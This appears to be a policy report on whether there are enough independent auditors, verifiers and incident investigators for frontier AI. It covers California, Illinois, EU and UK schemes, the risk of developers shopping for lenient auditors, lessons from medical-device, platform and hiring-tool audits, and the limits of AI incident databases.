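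Accenture's case shows how hard these rules could be to enforce. Accenture has a separate business deal with Anthropic, and it would be barred from covered audits of Anthropic if that deal would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture would make that judgement first, and the agency may investigate after somebody reports a violation. But auditors don't have to list their commercial ties on the register, so outsiders may not know there is anything to report.

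Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which should make it easy for accounting firms to register. If they register quickly, the number of registered auditors could grow much faster than the number of people who can test a frontier model.

AB 1405 also requires every audit report to describe the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. Planners badly need this information, and a collection of these statements would show what each developer withholds. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company and keep its records for ten years. California could make the law much more useful by also requiring auditors to file the statement of limits with the agency.

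### Designating verifiers under SB 813

Applying to become an IVO is voluntary. Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and documents that let the agency verify their claims, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and has people with sufficient technical expertise. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency has not yet written the detailed criteria, so nobody can say how many existing evaluators would meet them.

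An IVO may engage outside experts instead of employing its own, so the agency would need their names to avoid counting shared specialists twice.

IVOs may also accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must not depend on those companies for operations or management. An earlier draft ruled out financial dependence too, but the enacted text does not. An IVO that earned 90% of its income from one developer might still qualify if it convinced the agency that the money did not affect its judgement.

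The enacted version of SB 813 also drops a requirement that matters even more for measuring capacity. Earlier versions would have required the designated organisations to report each year on whether existing evaluation resources were adequate, giving California something close to an annual official statement of the shortfall. Under the enacted version, IVOs instead report on their standards and methods, changes to their application, and changes in governance or funding that bear on their independence. A planner might learn from these reports that an evaluator has a new funder, but not how many evaluations it completed.

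Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that the laws are meant to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a voluntary framework.

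SB 813 gives developers one modest incentive to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an early draft, courts hearing cases of personal injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This stronger protection would probably have brought IVOs more customers, and so more applicants, but it would also have given developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

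### What the executive order changed

Newsom brought several of the deadlines forward on 18 September, through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026):

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Auditor register, fees and a way to report misconduct | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
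| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not changed |
| Designation of the first IVO | None | None |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. A count of the entries in early 2028 will therefore miss auditors who are waiting for the deadline. The number may jump at the end of that year even if nobody has hired or trained new auditors.

IVOs' annual reports will take longer to appear because the first is due at least 12 months after designation. If the agency takes until May 2027 to publish the criteria, no report is likely before May 2028.

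### Licences and assignment by the state

The order also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside the large developers' laboratories. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for California to require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

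Under proposals reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would license AI auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

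State assignment of auditors would provide more information for a capacity map than the register would. To assign an evaluation, an official has to know which auditors have the right skills, which have a conflict of interest and which can start on time. If officials also recorded the date of each request they could not fill and what was missing, California would know a good deal about usable capacity after a year of assignments.

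Licensing could reduce capacity at first, since some organisations now doing this work might not qualify or might not apply. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, which suggests that many people in the field would accept some vetting. Established evaluators also have an interest in standards that they already meet and newcomers might not.

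The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. If evaluators could use CalCompute, they would depend less on free credits from the companies they test. But the surcharge would make audits more expensive, and it would raise nothing when an evaluator, like METR, takes no fee.

None of this is law yet, and California legislators could not introduce bills on it until 7 December. CalMatters notes that the report deals only with catastrophic risk, so a list of licensed auditors might leave out people who are good at finding discrimination or risks to children.

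### Illinois sets a date for demand

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, so audit firms are guaranteed some work and can plan their hiring around it. California has so far built a system for recognising auditors but does not require anyone to use them.

The duty will also produce evidence that a register cannot. If every developer gets a full audit on time in a given year, there were enough auditors for that kind of work that year. If a developer misses the deadline, officials can ask which auditors it approached, when, and on what terms. They should ask the same of the developers that meet it, because all of them may have hired the same firm.

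California's register is due only a month before 2028, which is late to choose an auditor and very late to train one. An Illinois official could still use it as a starting list.

### Three routes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already has a system for member states to designate organisations, called notified bodies, to assess whether regulated products meet EU law. An organisation applies to a national authority, naming the types of AI system it claims competence to assess, and often attaches an accreditation certificate. The authority checks the application and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. The Commission publishes the list of notified bodies.

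The rules for notified bodies give a planner the information about competence that California's legislators removed from AB 1405. Notified bodies must also have enough qualified staff permanently available, and must be independent of both the company they assess and its competitors. But they assess high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems, and not general-purpose models as such, so a ministry could not use even a long list of them to find out who can test a frontier model.

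For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators assess their models' serious risks, with two main exceptions. They do not need an external evaluator if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fail to appoint a qualified evaluator.

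A developer's failed search for evaluators could be strong evidence of a shortage, because it concerns a particular kind of work at a particular time. The developer's terms could also be the cause. If a company offers five days of access and insists on approving every publication, good evaluators may refuse even though they have staff available. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, would need to see the text of each call, the list of applicants and the reasons for rejecting them before it treated a failed search as proof that nobody was available.

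The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or a serious risk needs investigating. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers address the complaint that outsiders depend on a developer's goodwill, but they do not increase the number of experts available.

The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only of the company under investigation. While Tarnwick was consulting for developer A, AB 1405 would probably have allowed it to audit developer B, as long as the work for A gave it no stake in B's results. The Commission could not have appointed it to evaluate either developer. Such a strict rule makes sense when an expert will see a company's source code, but it could exclude many people with recent experience of frontier models.

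### Why Britain is starting with people

Britain's preference for certifying individual professionals before processes or firms has some merit. Officials need to know what a good process looks like before they can certify one, and they need a standard to check a firm against before they can accredit it. Neither is easy, because methods for testing AI agents are changing so fast. A person who understands experimental design or computer security can apply that knowledge to new methods.

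A register of people would also prevent the double counting of specialists in the Tarnwick example. If it recorded each person's employer, officials could see when a team lost its only specialist.

The disadvantage of certifying individuals is that frontier evaluation is team work. Five certified professionals at five firms may be unable to test anything together because they share no contract, secure computers or agreement with a developer. Personal certificates also provide little information about an employer's funders or clients. Certificates would have to expire fairly quickly, since skills in this field go out of date.

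Britain will therefore need some check on firms eventually. Meanwhile, it could ask certified people to record whom they work with, so that officials could count complete teams.

### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the US government create a single body to accredit auditors, collect money from developers and decide who audits whom. Their premise is that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by assessors the developers select. This is a fair description of most paid assessments but an exaggeration overall, since government institutes also test models and some outsiders test publicly available models uninvited.

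Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors under government oversight would be a better source of neutral technical judgement than an ordinary federal agency that did all the testing itself. They reason that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund, which would support the auditors, including new entrants. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor, so auditors would not have to please developers to win more work.

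The scheme's weakness is that developers opt in. A developer that dislikes its audit can no longer drop the auditor, but it can leave the scheme. If three developers each pay $4 million a year to fund 12 audits at $1 million each, one departure would remove a third of the fund's income, enough for four audits. The clearinghouse would face the pressure that auditors now feel, and might hesitate to assign its strictest auditors to the members most likely to leave. Compulsory fees would solve this problem, and requiring developers to commit for several years would reduce it.

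A pooled fund also needs enough accredited auditors to choose from. If the clearinghouse had accredited five teams for biological risk, and two had conflicts of interest and two were busy, it could only send the fifth, and the developer would know in advance who was coming. Neutral assignment works much better with spare capacity, so the fund would probably have to pay some teams to stay available between audits.

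Money alone would not secure access, as METR's investigation at OpenAI showed. A clearinghouse would also need standard access terms that every member accepts before learning which auditor it will be assigned.

### Would licensed verifiers behave like credit-rating agencies?

The idea behind IVOs is older than California's law. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out a similar scheme in 2023. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, has developed its own version. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to verify them. Developers that opt in gain some protection from liability, and a verifier can lose its licence if its clients fall short of the outcomes.

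Both groups have been involved in California policy. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November report.

Supporters hope that competition among verifiers will produce better tests, which a government department might be slow to develop. Private organisations can also hire quickly and pay more than most public employers. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that separating verification from government would protect the facts from political pressure.

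In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition among verifiers would do the opposite of what its supporters hope. Scholl compares verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency refused to give it the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but strict ones lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones came about a decade later and were too small to threaten them.

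A little arithmetic shows how much the freedom to choose can matter, even if no verifier is corrupt. Suppose there are n verifiers and each has an independent probability p of wrongly passing a particular unsafe model. If the developer can keep trying until one of them passes it, the probability that the model gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 5, this is about 0.41. If the state assigns one verifier and accepts its answer, the probability is 0.1. Real verifiers would often share blind spots, so the difference would be smaller, but more verifiers would still make it easier to shop around. The number of licensed firms could therefore grow while checks become weaker.

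The incentive might be even worse for frontier AI than it was for loans, because there are few large developers and a verifier with four clients can't easily afford to lose one.

SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, but that does not solve this problem. The rating agencies' conflict of interest came from wanting future business, and a developer can still pay a strict IVO in full and hire a different one the next year.

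Revoking licences is a stronger threat, but only if the government can manage without the offender. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. If only three IVOs in the country were licensed to test for biological risk, revoking one licence would leave two, so officials would be tempted to give the offender another chance.

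According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed different safeguards. Developers would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in them, give it access to an unredacted risk report and their most capable models, and let it publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. These terms would make a lenient review easier to spot, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

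Assignment by the state or a clearinghouse is the most direct answer to Scholl. He objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could compete for assignments instead. For example, a clearinghouse could give more work to the teams that find more faults in trial models. This would require scoring verifiers fairly, which is difficult but probably easier than making a company prefer a strict auditor to a friendly one.

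If a government is unwilling to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers, it could at least make switching visible. Verifiers would register every engagement when it begins and report whether it ended in a pass, a failure or an early termination. A developer that dismissed two verifiers before a third approved its model would then face questions about why.

Scholl is right about a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, but he goes too far in concluding that licensed verification can never be sensible, because his argument depends mainly on who chooses the verifier. Assigning verifiers to developers would still not fix every weakness. One reader of Scholl's article observed that a rating agency could at least read all the loans, while even an honest AI auditor can inspect only part of what happens inside a model.

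### What stays off the register

Even a well-run register is a poor guide to spare staff. AB 1405 gives auditors 90 days to update their published information after a material change, but developers often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. A firm could lose its whole cyber team and miss several evaluations before its entry changed. The entry might not change at all, since the firm never had to list the team. A planner has to ask firms about availability separately, and again shortly before the work begins.

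The quality of an auditor's work is also hard to judge from an application, because degrees, certificates and written procedures only show that it has prepared. An accrediting body could learn more by giving each applicant a model with ten planted faults and passing applicants that find at least eight. If an applicant has the same chance of finding each fault, regardless of which others it finds, one that normally finds 90% of faults would pass about 93% of the time, and one that normally finds half would pass about 5% of the time. The body would need new faults for each round, because applicants would soon learn the old ones.

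Some of the most capable organisations may never apply. Britain's AI Security Institute has no obvious reason to seek designation in California. A university group that tests public models may not do covered audits, and a small nonprofit may decide the fees and paperwork are not worthwhile while developers have no duty to hire an IVO. Officials can find many of these organisations by comparing the register with the evaluators named in system cards and joint test reports. They should ask those not on the register why they did not apply.

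## What audit laws already in force reveal about supply

No one will know until 2028 whether Illinois's frontier developers can find auditors, but some older laws have created demand for outside assessors, and their records show how supply responded. Supply seems to depend on who may do the work and how clearly the law defines it.

### Medical devices: a queue that lasted years

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires all but the lowest-risk devices to have a certificate from a notified body. It also made existing notified bodies apply again under stricter rules. National authorities designated the first in January 2019. The European Commission-funded *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2026) counted 39 designated bodies in April 2023, 50 in July 2024 and 53 in January 2026. These totals include one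 body that handles only laboratory tests, which have their own regulation.

Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from an association of notified bodies, gives its members' applications and certificates for each year since 2020. They look like annual figures but are almost certainly running totals. Team-NB puts its members' share of all certificates at 81%, and its 2025 figure of 13,953 is 81% of the 17,161 certificates that notified bodies had issued since the regime began. Subtracting each total from the next gives the work done in each year:

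| Year | New applications | Certificates issued | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 3,005 | 712 | 24 |
| 2022 | 4,949 | 1,547 | 31 |
| 2023 | 4,924 | 2,434 | 49 |
| 2024 | 6,396 | 4,810 | 75 |
| 2025 | 5,043 | 4,270 | 85 |

Output grew nearly sevenfold in three years but did not catch up with applications. Team-NB's membership changed over the period, so the trend is approximate.

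RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a 45% increase in certificates issued for devices and laboratory tests together, from 11,292 in 2024 to 16,453 in 2025. If these figures are running totals rather than annual counts, Team-NB's members issued about 5,565 certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025, a fall of 7%.

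EU lawmakers responded to the backlog by extending the deadlines. They had already delayed the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic, and certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. By March 2023, notified bodies had received almost 11,000 applications and issued fewer than 3,000 certificates. That month, lawmakers adopted Regulation 2023/607, which let many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September.

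Applications followed the new deadline closely. They rose by 2,849 in March and April 2024 and by 2,944 in May and June, about twice the earlier pace, and then by only 818 in July and August. A planner who looked only at the spring figures would have greatly overestimated normal demand. Applications can also understate what society needs, because manufacturers don't apply for products they have dropped. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules.

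### How the Commission measures certification capacity

The Commission's survey of notified bodies is the closest existing model for a capacity map that officials keep up to date. The Austrian institute and its partners ran 20 rounds between April 2023 and March 2026. They asked a short set of questions every two months, a longer set every four months, and questions about staff and clients once or twice a year.

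Every notified body answered in 18 of the 20 rounds. In the other two, which were early rounds when the researchers were asking monthly, only 27 and then 22 of the 39 bodies replied. Asking less often probably helped, as did reminders and phone calls. But the results are slow to appear, and the institute did not publish figures for the end of February 2026 until 2 July. Its contract ran out in June 2026, and whether the survey will continue is unconfirmed.

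Even with full participation, the figures don't give a true completion rate, because one application can lead to several certificates. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 32,898 device applications and issued 18,010 certificates, a ratio of 55%. But 9,724 of those applications were for changes to existing certificates, and only 9,664 of the certificates were first-time ones. The ratio of first-time certificates to the remaining 23,174 applications is 42%.

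Definitions also change. The running total of first-time certificates for manufacturers' quality management systems (the procedures by which they design and make devices) fell from 7,069 in October 2025 to 6,060 in December because a few notified bodies had changed how they counted.

Waiting times are long. Among notified bodies that had issued a quality-system certificate, 62% said the process took 13 to 18 months from the signed agreement. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 41% of bodies reported more than 18 months. Each body counts equally in these percentages, regardless of how many clients it has. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's previous survey round, only 17 of the 53 bodies had a system that could supply data on timelines, so many of the answers are probably estimates.

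Assessors cause only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the mid-2025 results, reports that files spent 58% of the process time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. In a 15-month process, the manufacturer would have the files for nearly nine months, so the process would still take almost 12 months if notified bodies halved their own time.

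Other answers support this. Of the 52 bodies that certify ordinary devices, 48 said manufacturers asked to postpone sending technical documents, and only 14 said that more than half of submissions arrived complete. By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 were taking new clients. Waits can therefore be long even when assessors are looking for work.

Refusals are a poor sign of a shortage of assessment capacity. Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3% of the total. The most common recorded reason was that the device was outside the types they were authorised to assess (156 cases), followed by incomplete applications (131). They cited insufficient resources only 30 times. However, an overloaded assessor can accept an application and leave it waiting, or discourage a client from applying, and the survey does not cover contacts before an application.

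According to the survey, notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff on assessments at the end of 2025, just 0.2% more than six months earlier, although two more bodies had joined. The number of in-house staff rose by 4%, while the number of contractors fell by 11%.

### Online platforms: reports on time, hard questions left open

The Digital Services Act requires annual audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each one chooses and pays its own auditor, and no authority designates the auditors.

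Services did not have to queue for auditors under the Digital Services Act. All 19 services in the first group had published an audit report by the end of 2024, about 15 months after their duties began. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found reports for 23 of the 25 services that had to publish one in the second round. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025, and KPMG does not explain why.

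Large accounting firms supplied most of this work. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Among eight social media platforms, Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY audited five, while KPMG, Deloitte and FTI Consulting had one each. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

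62.5² + 12.5² + 12.5² + 12.5² = 4,375

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration has a maximum of 10,000, for a monopoly, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. There are also few customers. In the first round, EY audited five designated services for Google and two for Meta, so two clients accounted for seven of the 19 audits.

Conflict-of-interest rules narrow the choice further. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars an auditor that has sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit. Large accounting firms also sell a lot of consulting, so a platform that has hired one of the three for such advice may have only two left to choose from.

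These audits are weak because the auditors declined to judge some provisions, a problem that more auditors would not have solved. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission, which was investigating the companies, might hold evidence they had not seen. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. An industry group that the firms belong to had recommended withholding conclusions in such cases. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

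In the first round, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also all stated that they expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. Yet many of the most important risks covered by the Act come from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation as well, so EY often used Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, Meta defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours.

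*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem partly to audit methods. The first audits followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. These methods work well for an approval process that changes little from month to month, but badly for an algorithm that responds differently to every user. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors used inconsistent methods across YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They propose that auditors run simulated user accounts and record what the algorithm shows those accounts.

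They also cite an experiment that shows why an auditor should not rely on what a platform says about itself. In it, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

The amount of work varies from audit to audit. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* found that an average of 109 obligations per service were out of scope in the first year.

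X's change of auditor resembles the auditor shopping that Scholl warned about in AI verification. FTI, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risks, and it did so even though the Commission was investigating X. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, reports that negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds and calls this a steady improvement. Some of the drop probably does reflect improvement, but replacing a strict auditor can also lower the figure.

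An auditor can keep a client after a critical report. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and was still its auditor in 2026, when it reached the same conclusion (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Of the 19 services that had been through two audit rounds by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

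### New York's hiring tools: 18 audit reports from 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023. The audit is fairly simple and compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers often use as a warning sign.

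For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and legally required notices to applicants from 13.

The search can't show whether New York was short of auditors. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If the students found no report for an employer, it may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have an audit they could not find, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

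The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, which is unknown. If 5% did, about 20 needed an audit, and 18 reports would mean that 92% of them had complied. If 40% did, about 156 needed one, and only 12% had complied. Both percentages of users are hypothetical, but the search results are consistent with either.

Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Several employers can also rely on one audit commissioned by the tool's vendor, so the 18 reports may come from fewer than 18 audits.

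Interviews give a better idea of what limited the work. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors who did have clients struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

The number of violations found also depends on who reviews the companies. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's own auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. To learn whether auditors are scarce, the city would have to ask employers which tools they use and which auditors turned them down.

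### Measures worth copying

An agency could collect the following figures from AI evaluators and auditors, with definitions that avoid the problems in the older records:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Applications | Every dated request for an assessment, including informal ones that the evaluator discouraged |
| Completions | Reports delivered in the period, with separate counts for full, reduced and repeat assessments |
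| Waiting time | Days from request to start and from start to report, with days spent waiting for the developer shown separately |
| Refusals | One main reason from a fixed list: staff, skills, access, conflict of interest, liability or other |
| Market share | Each evaluator's share of the staff-days worked, by type of risk and by developer |
| Questions left open | Each agreed question that the evaluator could not answer, and why |

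The last measure comes from the platform audits, where anyone counting only finished reports would have thought all was well. The agency should ask for figures for each period rather than running totals, so that a change in definition affects only later figures. It should also ask developers for the same dates, so that someone can investigate if an evaluator records a request in March and the developer says it asked in January.

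### Where frontier models differ

The device survey covers 13,619 clients, about 90% of which are small or medium-sized companies, so one client's behaviour hardly affects the totals. Frontier evaluators have only a handful of clients. If they receive 12 requests in a quarter, a second refusal raises the refusal rate from 8% to 17%. Published averages could also reveal confidential facts, because readers might easily guess which developer had kept an evaluator waiting. An agency would probably have to keep the detailed figures private and publish averages covering longer periods.

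Secrecy limits when AI evaluators can do their work. A notified body's staff can read a device manufacturer's documents when they have time, but evaluators get only brief access to unreleased models. An evaluator that is idle in April can't use those weeks to test a model that arrives in May.

A shortage of assessors lengthens the wait for new medical devices that need a certificate, because they can't go on sale without one. A frontier developer can generally release a model without an outside evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators usually doesn't create a queue. Instead, some models are released without an outside test or with a narrower one, and the average waiting time may look excellent. To detect the shortage, the agency would need to compare evaluators' records with a list of all major releases.

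Tests for frontier models are also much less settled than those for devices. Notified bodies work from detailed legal requirements and technical standards, while two AI evaluators may use different tasks to examine the same cyber risk and need very different amounts of time. The platform audits are a better precedent here, because auditors had no agreed benchmark for systemic risk. If an AI audit law doesn't define what counts as a sufficient test, auditors could deliver every report on schedule but base them largely on the developers' own definitions.

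## Organisations that collect and investigate AI incidents

AI incidents happen without warning, unlike audits, which are scheduled with the company, and they often happen inside companies that have reasons to keep quiet about them. A government therefore needs to know in advance who would hear about an incident and what they could do next.

The work divides into four functions, and few organisations perform more than one of them for AI:

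| Function | What it involves | Who does it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Running a channel for developers, victims and the public, with staff who read what arrives | California's Office of Emergency Services; the EU's AI Office |
| Cataloguing public cases | Finding news stories and other public accounts, and sorting them into searchable records | The AI Incident Database, the OECD's incidents monitor, AIAAIC |
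| Investigating causes | Using logs, tests and interviews to establish what went wrong | Mostly the developers themselves; METR once, at OpenAI's invitation |
| Passing warnings on | Telling other people who may be exposed to the same failure | MITRE, computer emergency response teams, the Frontier Model Forum |

The catalogues are public and easy to find. Counting them as capacity to respond to incidents would be much the same mistake as counting published audit methods as auditors.

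### Three catalogues of public cases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from Partnership on AI and modelled it on the aviation industry's use of incident reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs the database, which accepts reports of near misses and alleged harm.

The database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. Most contributors happen to come across an article about an incident and send it in. Human editors then decide whether it belongs in the database and whether it describes an incident already there.

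The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation funded by its member countries, automates most of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. As of January 2025, the monitor did not accept reports from the public, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

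The OECD monitor lists over six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but some of the difference comes from how it counts. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may record a later article about the same event as a new incident. It also includes stories about general patterns and potential vulnerabilities, which are not single incidents.

In 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for AI incident reporting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intended global benchmark. If officials in Canberra and Brussels both used the framework, it could help them compare reports. But it is a template, and governments still need somebody to receive the completed reports.

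AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope, which includes controversies over job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. Its editors add cases by hand and take public submissions. It had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Its current volume and funding are unconfirmed.

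These totals can't be added together, because the catalogues draw on many of the same news stories. Some newer projects also reuse older records. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

Public catalogues are also a weak basis for finding the causes of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Using public information, the AI Incident Database classified the cause as "distributional bias". To prevent a repeat, an engineer would want to know which training data produced the remarks and why no filter stopped them. Newspapers are unlikely to report these details.

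### Why news counts do not measure frequency

It is tempting to treat a rising number of catalogued incidents as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations people have with a chatbot. If exposure doubles, harm per conversation falls by a fifth, and greater press interest doubles the share of harms that reach the database, the number of recorded incidents rises by a factor of 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, even though the chatbot has become safer per conversation.

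Small changes in reporting can have a large effect on the number of incidents in a database because each case has to pass six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If 60% of cases pass each filter, the database captures 0.6^6, or about 4.7%, of all harms. At 70% it captures about 11.8%, so the count would be two and a half times as high even if harm occurred just as often.

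*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, which would reduce reporting. The number of reports alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few entries combined multiple cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of conversations they described rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither is a believable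 estimate of how much more often this happened, since much of the second rise probably comes from OpenAI's decision to publish a figure.

The catalogues also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined 1,331 incidents from the three catalogues, all involving children, and found a similar weakness. A child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, for instance, rarely produces a single event that a journalist can report.

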